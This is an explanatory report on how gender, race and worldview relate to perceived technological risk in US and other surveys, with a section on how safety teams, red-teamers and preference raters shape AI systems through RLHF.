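# Gender, race and worldview in the perception of technological risk, and who judges risk in AI safety

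## How perceived risk is measured, and who judges risk in AI development

Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges a hazard to be. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate hazards on a scale, and they treat it separately from the harm a hazard does, which they estimate from accident records, exposure data and models. Psychologists took up the subject in the 1970s, partly to explain why the public dreaded some technologies, especially nuclear power, far more than technical experts did. *Risk Perception* (Siegrist and Árvai, 2020), a review of forty years of this work, distinguishes studies of what makes a hazard frightening from studies of who finds it frightening. Research on gender, race and worldview (a person's general preference about how society should be ordered) belongs to the second group. Its best-known result is the white male effect, the finding in US surveys that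 white men rate most hazards as less risky than white women and people of colour do.

AI companies also depend on people's judgments of danger. Staff decide which risks deserve attention, testers look for failures, and large numbers of raters mark answers as better or worse. These people are not a random sample of the population, so a pattern found in national surveys may not apply to them.

### How a survey turns opinions into numbers

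Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) used the standard form of the method in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*. Over the winter of 1992–93, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,512 English-speaking Americans and asked them to rate the health risk from 25 hazards, including nuclear waste, pesticides in food, suntanning and street drugs. Respondents chose one of four answers for each hazard, from "almost no health risk" to "high health risk", which the researchers coded as 1 to 4. A group mean is the average of one group's answers for a single hazard, while a person's hazard index is the average of their answers across all 25. Someone who answers "high" ten times, "moderate" ten times and "slight" five times has an index of (40 + 30 + 10) / 25 = 3.2.

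The index is more stable than any single answer, but it hides which hazards produce a difference. It also treats the step from "slight" to "moderate" as equal to the step from "moderate" to "high", an assumption no one has measured. Question wording also affects the results. Flynn and colleagues asked about risk to the American public as a whole, and suspected that the racial gap would have been wider had they asked nonwhite respondents about risk to people like themselves. About half the people they tried to reach took part.

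### Why a gap does not show who is right

Suppose women in such a survey give a waste incinerator an average rating of 3.0 and men give it 2.6. One group may be closer to the truth, but we cannot tell which from these ratings, because "moderate health risk" has no unit.

Even where good records exist, people can disagree about which unit to use. In *The Psychology of risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the 1994 survey, points out that between 1950 and 1970 accidental deaths in American coal mining fell a great deal per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal would say the mines had become safer, but a union leader would not. Slovic also reports that experts' ratings of risk closely follow expected annual deaths. Lay people can estimate annual deaths fairly well if asked, but their ratings of "risk" depend more on other things,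 such as whether the hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. So two people can agree about the number of deaths but rate the risk differently. They can also agree on the risk but disagree about accepting it. In Science News' *Risky Business*, the philosopher Nils-Eric Sahlin imagines two people who both put the probability of a fatal accident at 0.9, but only one of them thinks the venture is worth it.

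Slovic goes further and concludes that there is no such thing as "real risk". That seems stronger than the examples support, since deaths per ton did fall, and the argument holds without it. A risk rating mixes beliefs about facts with views about which harms count. A group can be plainly wrong about the facts, but showing this requires a question with a checkable answer, and there are few such questions for a hazard with no accident record.

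### Reading a difference between groups

In an invented example, five women and five men are asked about the incinerator. The women answer 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2, an average of 3.0, and the men answer 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, an average of 2.6. The averages differ by 0.4 points, yet four of the five women can each be paired with a different man who gave the same answer. The economist Julie Nelson uses this share, called the index of similarity, to measure overlap. Here it is 0.8. In *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?* (2012), she reanalyzed the data from 24 published articles on sex and risk and found that most of the articles yielded no value below 0.8.

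A gap in points is hard to interpret without knowing how much people vary. A standardised effect size divides the gap by that variation. The usual one is Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of group A} - \text{mean of group B}}{s}$$

where *s* is the pooled standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average of that person's own group. In a larger invented survey, let women average 2.98 on the hazard index and men 2.70, with *s* = 0.8. Then *d* = 0.28 / 0.8 = 0.35. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, 36% of the women score below the average man. Pick one woman and one man at random and the woman has the higher score about 60 times in 100. For comparison, *d* for the difference in height between men and women is about 2.6.

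Real surveys of hazards give values about this size or smaller. Nelson calculated *d* for the statistically significant gender gaps in two American studies. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.33 in a 2000 study by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, and from 0.15 to 0.36 in a 2007 study by Dan Kahan and colleagues.

A gap of this size can still be statistically significant if enough people answer. With 50 women and 50 men, the gap of 0.28 is 1.75 times its standard error (the amount such a gap typically varies from sample to sample), which falls short of the usual threshold for significance. With 1,000 of each, it is nearly eight times its standard error, and chance is no longer a serious explanation. The overlap between women's and men's scores is the same in both cases. Flynn and colleagues' survey data also show overlap. They separated out the 246 white men with the lowest scores on the hazard index,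 and 101 of the 659 white women in the survey scored below the highest-scoring man in that subgroup.

Small effects can still be harmful. In the invented survey, about 16% of men and 26% of women would score above 3.5, so a process that selected only the most worried people would noticeably overrepresent women. Nelson makes a similar point about promotions that go only to people at the top of a distribution.

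Groups also differ in more than one way at a time, so researchers use a regression with controls to estimate how much of a gap remains between people who are alike in other respects. For example, everyone with a high income might rate the incinerator 2 and everyone with a low income might rate it 3, whatever their sex. If 75 of 100 men but only 25 of 100 women had high incomes, men would average 2.25 and women 2.75. Controlling for income would eliminate this half-point gap.

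In the 1994 survey, the gap in perceived risk between white men and everyone else remained after adjusting for other differences. Flynn and colleagues first predicted the hazard index only from whether the respondent was a white man. The standardised coefficient was 0.33 in size, meaning that the index shifts by 0.33 standard deviations when the predictor shifts by one. They then added education, income, age, politics, children at home, perceived control over health risks and the importance people attached to technology, and the coefficient fell only to 0.31. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that white men rate hazards lower simply because they are richer or better educated, but it cannot rule out factors the researchers did not measure. Adjusting can also remove part of the effect under study. If being a white man gives someone more control over his life, and that control lowers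 perceived risk, then holding control fixed removes that part of the effect.

Sometimes the size of the gap depends on another trait, so no single number describes it. Statisticians call this an interaction effect. Suppose women and men who live beside the incinerator both average 3.2, while elsewhere women average 2.9 and men 2.3. The gender gap is zero beside the incinerator and 0.6 elsewhere. If half the sample lives in each place, the overall gap is 0.3, which doesn't match the gap in either place.

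Flynn and colleagues found that white women gave significantly higher risk ratings than white men on all 25 hazards, whereas nonwhite women and men differed significantly on only one, stress. However, the survey included only 117 nonwhite women and 97 nonwhite men, and a small sample can miss a gap that a large one would detect. A stricter test compares the gender gap among white respondents directly with the gap among nonwhite respondents, instead of testing whether each gap differs from zero.

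### Who judges risk when a company builds an AI system

A safety team is the staff who decide which AI risks to study, how to test for them and what level of risk is acceptable. They set priorities, such as whether the next round of tests should cover help with weapons or emotional dependence on a chatbot, and thresholds, such as how often a model may fail before the company holds it back. Setting a threshold is a judgment about acceptable risk, even though it doesn't use a survey scale, and a handful of people may make it.

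Red-teamers try to make a system behave harmfully so that developers can fix the fault. They decide where to look, so a danger none of them thinks of may go untested. Preference raters compare or score a system's outputs, and developers use these judgments to train or test a model. Raters usually follow written instructions and have much less discretion than a safety team, but they make far more judgments.

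*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google project that included some of these jobs. People were told to provoke an unsafe answer from a chatbot in conversations of up to five turns. A crowd of raters then judged each conversation for problems such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. In-house trust-and-safety experts also labeled one set of 350 conversations. Developers often treat such an expert rating, or gold rating, as the correct answer.

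The project collected about 70 to 120 ratings per conversation, while most annotation tasks use three to five. Small panels can magnify a difference between groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would call a reply unsafe, and a majority vote of three raters decides the label. Three raters from the first group will label it unsafe about 65% of the time, and three from the second about 35%, so a 20-point difference in individual ratings becomes a 30-point difference in labels.

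### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Raters' preferences enter a language model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents the method as a way to handle goals that are hard to specify. In Lambert's account, developers start with a model that can follow questions, collect human preferences to train a second model that predicts them, and then use those predictions to tune the first model.

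For Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, the rater wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model and chose one according to Meta's criteria. The rater also marked how much better the chosen response was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure", according to *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024). *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected more than a million of these comparisons, focusing on helpfulness and safety.

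Each comparison then becomes a record of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers often discard the strength of the preference at this point. The basic record also has no field for the rater's identity or reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such data as ground truth, because reasonable annotators may disagree and some will reward a confident but wrong answer.

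The records train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, *r*. The standard method converts the difference between two scores into a probability, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a user asks how to stop taking an antidepressant. Response A says to see a doctor first, and response B gives a schedule for reducing the dose. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. If the rater chose A, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater chose B, training shifts the scores in the other direction, and by more, because the prediction was further off. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. *From Approximation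 to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences, which is related to the regressions that survey researchers run.

When groups of raters differ in their preferences, the ranking of answers can depend on how many raters come from each group. Suppose 80% of one group and only 40% of another prefer the cautious answer A to B, a far wider split than hazard surveys usually find between women and men. With equal numbers from each group, 60% of the records favour A, and the best-fitting scores put A ahead by 0.41. If nine raters in ten come from the second group, only 44% of the records favour A, and B comes out ahead by 0.24, even though nobody's preferences have changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the result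 depends on whom the developers sample and how they combine the answers.

In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Human raters' influence on the finished system varies. Lambert writes that RLHF is now one component of a longer process that includes training on tasks whose answers a program can verify, and preference labels can also come from experts or other AI systems.

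A gap in the population could therefore disappear before it affects a product. Employers choose the people who take these jobs, and those people choose the work, so they may not differ in the way the public does. Detailed guidelines may leave raters little room to apply their own sense of danger, or the training may remove whatever influence remains. Researchers need to establish whether the differences found in surveys also exist among the people who set thresholds, search for failures and supply labels, and, if so, whether those differences change what companies build.

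## National surveys of nuclear, chemical and biotechnology hazards

Slovic and his colleagues found the white male effect by accident. Their 1992–93 telephone survey had 155 questions, and Slovic told Science News that during the analysis they "just happened to run the data by race and gender". Several dozen earlier studies had found that women rated hazards as more dangerous than men did, but few researchers had looked at race. One exception was Savage, who found in a 1993 paper cited by Flynn and colleagues that Black Americans felt more threatened than white Americans by plane crashes, house fires, car accidents and stomach cancer. A pattern found by accident may be a fluke, so the later surveys matter as much as the first.

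### The 1994 results

The response rate was 50.7%. Of the 1,512 respondents, 1,489 gave their race or ethnic background: 616 white men, 659 white women, 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women. The table shows their average ratings on the scale from 1 to 4.

| Hazard | White men | White women | Nonwhite men | Nonwhite women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Nuclear power plants | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
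| Chemical pollution | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Genetically engineered bacteria | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Hazard index (all 25 hazards) | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

White men have the lowest average in every row, and their ratings differed significantly from those of nonwhite men on 20 of the 25 hazards. Even so, an average of 2.8 is close to "moderate health risk", and 49% of white men put nuclear waste in the top category, compared with 23% for nuclear power plants and 12% for genetically engineered bacteria.

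White men were less likely than everyone else to call each hazard a "high" risk, whether or not it involved technology. The difference was largest for suntanning and stress, closely followed by nuclear power and nuclear waste, and smallest for medical X-rays and computer screens.

The gender gap and the racial gap were also widest for different hazards. Women and men differed most about stress, which had one of the narrowest gaps between white and nonwhite respondents. The racial gap was among the widest for bacteria in food, pesticides in food and genetically engineered bacteria, and the last of these had one of the narrowest gender gaps. If both gaps had a single cause, we would expect the hazards to rank more similarly on each.

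Flynn and colleagues also concluded that nonwhite men and women resembled each other far more than white men and women did, because they differed significantly only on stress. The data support this conclusion less well. On the hazard index, the gender gap was 0.3 points among white respondents and 0.2 among nonwhite ones, and for chemical pollution it was 0.2 in both groups. Because the survey had so few nonwhite respondents, a gender gap among them had to be about two and a half times as wide as one among white respondents to count as significant. The gap may well have been smaller among nonwhite respondents, as the figures for nuclear power suggest, but the survey can't show that it was absent.

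The regressions also show a larger gap by sex than by race. When each was the only predictor of the hazard index, sex had a standardised coefficient of 0.29 in size and race had one of 0.18. Adding education, income, politics and the other controls reduced the coefficient for race to 0.15, and Flynn and colleagues report that the one for sex also shrank very little. Being a white man was a stronger predictor than either trait separately, with a coefficient of 0.33. But it accounted for 11% of the variation (0.33 squared), and most of the disagreement about hazards was among people of the same sex and race.

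### The 246 white men

Flynn and colleagues then asked which white men were responsible for the effect. They removed white men one at a time, starting with the lowest hazard index, until the average of those remaining matched the average of all the women and nonwhite men. This removed 246 men and left 370.

The procedure can't establish that there are two kinds of white men, one of which sees the world as everyone else does, because it would produce such a subgroup from almost any data. Suppose two bell curves have equal width, but one is shifted downwards. Removing people from the bottom of the lower curve raises its average until it matches the other. The share that must be removed depends only on how far apart the curves were. In the 1994 survey, a correlation of 0.33 corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between white men and everyone else. (Gaps on an index tend to be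 larger in these units than gaps on a single question, since averaging 25 answers cancels much of the noise.) Closing a gap of that size between two bell curves means removing about 44% of the lower group, close to the 40% that Flynn and colleagues removed.

So the subgroup is about as large as we would expect if the whole distribution of white men's scores were shifted downwards. The real scores bunch slightly more at the bottom, which is weak evidence for a separate class of men. White men made up more than two-thirds of the lowest-scoring quarter of the sample, compared with about 63% under the two bell curves.

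Later papers also disagree about how large the subgroup was. The abstract of *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000), by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, attributes the 1994 result mainly to 30% of white men, and *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* puts the share at around one-third. The counts in Flynn and colleagues' manuscript support neither figure, since 246 of 616 men is 40%. The discrepancy matters less than it might seem, because the share measures the size of a gap rather than the number of people in a natural group.

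Compared with the other 1,243 respondents, the 246 men were better educated (42.7% had a college or postgraduate degree, against 26.3%), richer (32.1% had household incomes above $50,000, against 21.0%) and more conservative (48.0% against 33.2%), but they did not differ in age. More of them trusted the experts and engineers who build, operate and regulate nuclear power plants (62.6% against 39.7%), and more trusted government and industry to manage technological risks (48.0% against 31.1%). Half of them rejected the idea that local residents should be able to close a nuclear plant they thought badly run, twice the share among the other respondents. They were also less supportive of equal rights and redistribution, attitudes that later researchers treated as part of a worldview.

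None of these answers defines the group, since most of the 246 had no degree and fewer than half trusted government and industry. Also, 873 of the 1,243 other respondents were women or nonwhite men, so some of the difference in income and schooling may just be the difference between white men in general and everyone else. Comparing the 246 with the other 370 white men would have separated the two. And 124 women and nonwhite men scored lower than the highest-scoring member of the subgroup, but Flynn and colleagues don't say whether these 124 people shared the subgroup's views. A later study of African Americans, described in an article in Ensia, suggests that some of them might have. The study identified a segment with little concern for the natural environment, whose members perceived risk much as well-educated, conservative white men do.

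### A second survey with more nonwhite respondents

Researchers at Slovic's firm, Decision Research, returned to the question with a national survey between September 1997 and February 1998. To reach more people of colour, they had interviewers call extra numbers in census tracts where most residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. They also used a list of telephone numbers selected by surname to find more Asian respondents. Interviewers completed 1,204 interviews. The response rate was 46.8% overall but only 32.6% in the Asian part of the sample.

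Finucane and colleagues published results from this survey in 2000. *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk* (Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic, 2004) used the same interviews. The two papers therefore count as one replication of the white male effect, by a team that overlapped with the original study's team, although they are often listed as separate confirmations.

Finucane's team asked about 13 hazards to respondents and their families and 27 hazards to the public. According to Science News, women and nonwhite respondents gave higher risk estimates on every personal question and nearly all the public ones. This partly resolves a doubt about the 1994 survey, which covered only risk to the public. Satterfield and colleagues also found a similar pattern for both kinds of question, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on whether people are judging personal or public risk.

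Satterfield and colleagues used the larger nonwhite sample, with 245 men and 275 women, to analyse 19 of the public hazards. White men again gave the lowest ratings on nearly everything, with motor vehicles an exception. Nonwhite women tended to give the highest ratings, which were significantly above those of white men on all 19 hazards, white women on 11 and nonwhite men on 10. A stricter correction for the number of comparisons cut the last two counts to 8 and 2. The small sample in 1994 therefore at least partly explains the apparent agreement between nonwhite women and men in that survey, but how much they agreed in the second survey depends on the choice of test.

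Pooling everyone who isn't white also hides differences. African-American women rated 13 of the 19 hazards higher than African-American men did, and Hispanic women also rated 13 higher than Hispanic men did. Asian women rated only five higher than Asian men did. Satterfield and colleagues called the pooled category "admittedly reductionist" but defended it, arguing that no single group was consistently more or less worried than the others. Finucane and colleagues emphasised the variation more, and concluded that the distinction between white men and others was "more complex than originally thought".

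When Satterfield and colleagues again set aside the low-scoring white men, they had to remove 48% of all white men in the survey. A group that includes nearly half of white men is hard to call an unusual minority. Like the 246, its members were better educated, richer and more conservative than other respondents. The finding on trust held up less well. White men in the second survey trusted the managers of technology more than other people did, but they trusted government less and, according to Satterfield and colleagues, preferred to manage risks themselves.

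### Asian-American men, polluted regions and Sweden

The 1994 survey included 113 Black respondents, 58 Hispanic, 28 American Indian and 15 Asian. Only eight of the respondents were Asian men, too few to tell whether Asian men rated hazards as white men did. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* notes that Finucane's team later found that the two groups gave similar ratings for certain risks.

In a comparison published in 2003 of white, African-American, Mexican-American and Taiwanese-American respondents, Taiwanese-American men, like white men, rated health and technology risks low, while African Americans rated them high. The men in both groups who gave low ratings also shared an individualist worldview. These patterns did not extend to financial activities, where white men's ratings were not distinctive. If these results hold more widely, being white does not produce the low ratings, and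 the men who give them do not see unusually little risk in everything.

Other studies surveyed people who live near environmental hazards. Marshall (2004), in *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk*, surveyed residents of "Cancer Alley", the heavily industrial stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. Women saw environmental risks as more serious than men did, and Black residents saw them as more serious than white residents did. White men, who saw the least risk, and Black women, who saw the most, accounted for most of both differences, and both groups remained distinct after Marshall controlled for other variables. This result is closer to the second national survey, which also found two distinct groups, than to the first, which found one. Marshall, Picou and Formichella (2003), in *Environmental Risk Perceptions And The White Male Effect*, studied counties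 around Mobile Bay and the Gulf of Mexico, where mercury had led to health warnings about eating fish. White men there were also more accepting of environmental risks than other groups, especially risks to human health.

These regional studies are evidence against the idea that white men rate the risks low merely because they live far from the pollution. Differences in exposure could still explain part of the pattern, because people in the same county can vary greatly in how close they live to a chemical plant or how much local fish they eat.

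The evidence from outside the United States is mixed. In a Canadian survey that Flynn and colleagues cite, women gave higher risk ratings than men to all of the 38 hazards except heart pacemakers. In Sweden, a national survey of 1,472 people in the winter of 2005 showed no significant difference between women and men, although people with foreign backgrounds perceived more risk than people born there. The researchers attributed the lack of a gender gap to Sweden's relative equality between the sexes, and proposed renaming the white male effect the "societal inequality effect".

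A sample of that size would have had a good chance of detecting an average gap of 0.15 standard deviations, much smaller than the American gaps on the hazard index. But an average can hide gaps that run in opposite directions. Swedish surveys from 2005 to 2008 showed that men rated well-known and dreaded hazards lower than women did, and rated hazards people can control higher. Nuclear waste is a standard example of a dreaded hazard, so the lack of an overall gap doesn't mean Swedish women and men agreed about hazards of that kind. Sweden also differs from the United States in many ways besides equality, and one country is weak evidence for renaming the effect.

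### What might explain the gaps

Researchers had earlier suggested biological reasons for the gender gap, such as that women worry more about health and safety because they give birth or are physically more vulnerable. Flynn and colleagues thought their data made this less plausible, since biological factors should affect nonwhite women and men too. Their argument depends on there being little or no gender gap among nonwhite respondents, which was the least certain result in the first survey and seemed even less certain after the second.

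The psychologist Margo Wilson objected for a different reason, telling Science News that the researchers had misrepresented what a biological model would predict. She and Martin Daly had argued that young, single men may gain an evolutionary advantage from ignoring certain dangers, if daring attracts mates. Nuclear technology is far too recent to have shaped any such tendency, so in her view questions about it can't support or refute the theory. She also thought the right comparison was between women and men from closely matched backgrounds, since a large cultural difference can hide a sex difference. Men kill men more often than women kill women in every culture she and Daly studied, yet women in Chicago kill other women at a higher rate than men in England kill other men.

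That is a fair criticism of the claim that the surveys rule out biology, but it means that biology explains little here. If an evolved taste for danger doesn't apply to nuclear waste and pesticides, it doesn't explain why men rate them as less risky. The surveys also show no sign of a young-male effect, because the white men who gave low risk ratings were about the same age as everyone else in both 1992–93 and 1997–98.

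The caregiving explanation holds up somewhat better, mainly because the surveys barely tested it. On this account, women learn to nurture and protect, and so are quicker to see threats to health. When Flynn and colleagues controlled for whether there were children under 18 at home, the effect of sex scarcely changed. This is evidence against a simple version in which looking after children makes people cautious, but it reveals little about the effect of upbringing, which would influence women with and without children. A general habit of care might explain why the gender gap covers stress and suntanning as well as nuclear power. But it would also predict a gender gap among Asian Americans, and Asian women rated most of the 19 hazards no higher than Asian men did.

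Of the proposed explanations, the one with the least support is that women fear nuclear power and chemicals because fewer of them have studied science. In one of Satterfield and colleagues' regressions, more schooling went with lower perceived risk (a standardised coefficient of magnitude 0.18), but the effect of gender was still 0.22, so women and men with equal schooling still disagreed. The gap also extends to alcohol and AIDS, which require no physics to understand, and even women who are physical scientists perceive more nuclear risk than their male colleagues do. Years of schooling are a crude measure of what someone knows about radiation, and a test of factual knowledge would provide better evidence. On the current evidence, there is little reason to think that teaching people science would close the gap.

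Flynn and colleagues favoured an explanation based on power. They suggested that white men may see less risk because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from so much of it", while women and nonwhite men have less control and benefit less. They presented this as a conjecture that their survey could not fully test. The philosopher Nils-Eric Sahlin told Science News that if the sociological explanation is right, the effect isn't fixed, and whichever group controls society's hazards a century from now will worry least.

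Satterfield and colleagues designed part of the 1997–98 survey to test this explanation. They measured vulnerability with six questions about discrimination, control over health risks, personal health, the quality of respondents' medical care, whether respondents felt their world was falling apart, and whether people like them were benefiting from economic growth. They measured belief in environmental injustice with four more questions, including one about whether minority communities have to accept more industrial pollution for economic reasons. Each set of questions formed an index from 1 to 4.

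Both indices predicted perceived risk. People who often felt discriminated against rated all 19 hazards as riskier, with the largest differences for environmental hazards such as stored nuclear waste, chemical manufacturing and lead. For 13 of the hazards, respondents in the top third on both indices gave ratings at least 0.6 points higher than those in the bottom third on both. The difference was small for motor vehicles and having multiple sexual partners, both familiar risks that people take voluntarily.

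Vulnerability and a sense of injustice could account for much of the racial gap, but most of the gender gap remains unexplained. With only race and gender in the regression, their coefficients were 0.22 and 0.28 in absolute size. Adding the two indices cut the race coefficient to 0.10 but the gender coefficient only to 0.24. Further controls for education, income, age, politics and church attendance reduced them to 0.09 and 0.22.

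White men averaged 1.96 on the vulnerability index and white women 2.05, compared with 2.24 for nonwhite men and 2.30 for nonwhite women. About half of nonwhite respondents said they often felt discriminated against, but only 18% of white men and 21% of white women did. If this kind of vulnerability drove the ratings, white women should rate hazards much as white men do. The explanation could still hold if the index missed what makes women feel vulnerable. It has no question about violence, for instance, which Flynn and colleagues had suggested might sensitise women to other dangers.

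Even for race, caution is warranted because some of the questions come close to asking about perceived risk itself. One vulnerability item asks whether respondents have little control over risks to their health, and one injustice item asks whether the government should restrict hazardous facilities in minority communities. Anyone who thinks such facilities are dangerous has a reason to agree with the second. Seeing hazards everywhere could also make people feel vulnerable, rather than the other way around.

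Satterfield and colleagues also looked only at respondents with high scores on both indices, and found that the white men among them no longer differed noticeably from the others. The comparison included only 34 white men, so a fair-sized difference could have gone undetected, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

Some of the racial gap may reflect experience. In the 1994 survey, 45% of white respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with about 71% of Black respondents and about 75% of Hispanic respondents. Flynn and colleagues cite evidence that people of colour are more exposed to many toxic substances and that lead poisoning is much more common among children of colour. People asked about risk to "the American public" may well answer from what they have seen nearby. If so, part of the gap would come from accurate observation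 of different places, and feelings of powerlessness would explain less of it.

Branden Johnson, who studied risk at New Jersey's environmental protection agency, raised a broader question about the influence of identity, meaning the part that sex and ethnicity play in how people see themselves. The question arises with Taiwanese-American men. They belong to an ethnic minority in the United States, so a theory based on the advantages of being white would predict high risk ratings from them. That theory could still be right if their incomes or sense of control resembled those of white men. Otherwise, the individualist outlook they share with white men is the more promising explanation.

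## Surveys that measure worldview

To test whether people's views of society matter more than their race or sex, researchers have to ask the same people about both hazards and society. They also need a theory of why someone's opinion of free markets or equal rights would affect how dangerous a nuclear plant seems to them.

### The cultural theory of risk

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people fear the dangers that reflect badly on social arrangements they already dislike. On this theory, an argument about pollution is partly an argument about how people should live together, because anyone who says a factory is poisoning a river is also accusing its owners and giving the government a reason to control them. People who think business breeds inequality and selfishness will readily believe the accusation, while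 people who admire business will look for reasons to doubt it.

Douglas sorted outlooks along two dimensions, "grid" and "group". On a chart, grid is the vertical axis and runs from hierarchy at the top to egalitarianism at the bottom. People near the top think sex, age, family or office should determine who does what and who defers to whom, while people near the bottom think anyone should be able to fill any role. Group is the horizontal axis and runs from individualism on the left, where people fend for themselves, to communitarianism on the right, where they depend on one another. The axes form four quadrants, with hierarchical individualists at the top left and egalitarian communitarians at the bottom right.

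For environmental hazards, the theory predicts the least worry at the top left and the most at the bottom right. Individualists resist warnings about pollution because these justify restrictions on business. Hierarchists resist them because the warnings imply that the people who run industry and government are incompetent.

Douglas and Wildavsky thought people hold such beliefs because the beliefs help sustain their way of life. Many social scientists distrust this kind of explanation, which seems to treat a way of life as an agent that can arrange its own survival. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan, a law professor at Yale, looks for the cause in individual psychology instead. His research team's main candidate is identity-protective cognition, the tendency to credit or dismiss evidence of danger in ways that protect the standing of one's group.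 A rancher who decided that cattle were dangerously warming the climate would be condemning his own work and most of his friends' work, so he has a motive to find the evidence weak.

### Turning an outlook into a score

Kahan and his collaborators measured worldview by asking people how strongly they agreed with statements such as these:

| End of the scale | Statement |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." |
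| Egalitarianism | "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society." |
| Individualism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." |
| Communitarianism | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |

The researchers reversed the scoring of the egalitarian and communitarian statements and averaged the answers, so each person received one score for hierarchy and one for individualism.

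Earlier surveys mostly followed Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, who used a separate scale for each outlook. One person could therefore score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, in which case the theory makes no clear prediction. Answers to statements on the same Dake scale also often agreed poorly with one another. Kahan presents his two scales as solving both problems. They do solve the first, but the better agreement among answers may be partly due to his scales having more statements. Across 73 survey studies published since 1990, scales in the Dake tradition were much less reliable overall, but about as reliable as scales in the Kahan tradition with a similar number of statements.

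### The 2004 survey

In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), Kahan, Braman and colleagues used the new scales to explain the white male effect. The 2005 working paper behind that article, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, contains the full tables. Between June and September 2004, interviewers surveyed 1,844 American adults by telephone, including an extra sample of 242 African Americans. The response rate was about 42%. Respondents rated on a four-point scale how strongly they agreed that pollution, global warming and living near a nuclear plant were dangerous, and the researchers averaged the three answers.

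The white male effect appeared again, with white men averaging 2.83, white women 3.13, Black women 3.31 and Black men 3.33. Worldviews also differed between these groups. When the researchers split the sample at the median of each scale, 49% of white men fell in the hierarchical individualist quadrant, compared with 31% of white women, 11% of Black women and 8% of Black men. Egalitarian communitarians made up 58% of Black men and 20% of white men.

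The next table shows the average environmental risk score in each quadrant.

| | Hierarchical individualist | Hierarchical communitarian | Egalitarian individualist | Egalitarian communitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

White men with opposite worldviews, hierarchical individualist and egalitarian communitarian, differ by 0.62 points in how they rate the hazards, about twice the gap between white men and white women overall. Egalitarian communitarian white men rate the hazards almost as high as everyone else does.

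Black respondents' scores barely change from one quadrant to another. However, the 3.21 for hierarchical individualist Black men comes from only about 12 people, so its margin of error is roughly 0.3 points. That is precise enough to distinguish them from white men in the same quadrant, but not to show that worldview has no influence on Black men's ratings. The quadrants are also coarse. Few Black respondents scored high on hierarchy, so those above the median were probably only just above it, while many white men were well above it.

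### How much worldview explains

A regression avoids this problem by using each person's exact scores. The researchers first predicted environmental concern from sex, race, age, income, education, taste for thrills, political ideology and party. The standardised coefficient was 0.14 for being female and 0.05 for being Black. When they added the two worldview scales, the coefficient for being Black dropped to 0.02 and was no longer statistically significant, while the coefficient for being female fell only to 0.11.

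The researchers concluded that Black Americans worry more about the environment because more of them are egalitarian and communitarian. The drop from 0.05 to 0.02 is weak evidence for this, though it may be largely right, because controls for ideology and party had already accounted for most of the racial gap before worldview entered the regression. By a rough calculation from the averages, if white men kept their own ratings within each quadrant but had Black men's mix of worldviews, their average would rise from 2.83 to about 3.09, closing half the gap with Black men. With white women's mix, it would rise only to 2.92, closing less than a third of the gender gap. Finer worldview categories would probably increase both shares, but most of the gender gap seems to lie between women and men with similar worldviews.

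The next regression tested whether the effect of worldview differed by sex. People of both sexes worried less about the environment the more hierarchical they were, but the decline was steeper for men. The gender gap was therefore wide among hierarchists and narrow among egalitarians. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* attributes this to social roles. In a traditional hierarchy, men run industry and government while women run the household, so an attack on industry threatens men's standing more. Individualists of both sexes earn respect in the market, so individualism should lower men's and women's concern equally. The evidence for this contrast is weaker, because the estimated interaction between sex and individualism was about as large as the one between sex and hierarchy (0.25 against 0.24), though less certain (*p* = 0.09).

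Finally, the researchers reran the first regression without the worldview scales and with a marker for hierarchical white men. The coefficient for being female fell from 0.14 to 0.03, and neither sex nor race remained significant. They took this as confirmation that hierarchical white men accounted for all of the variation by sex and race.

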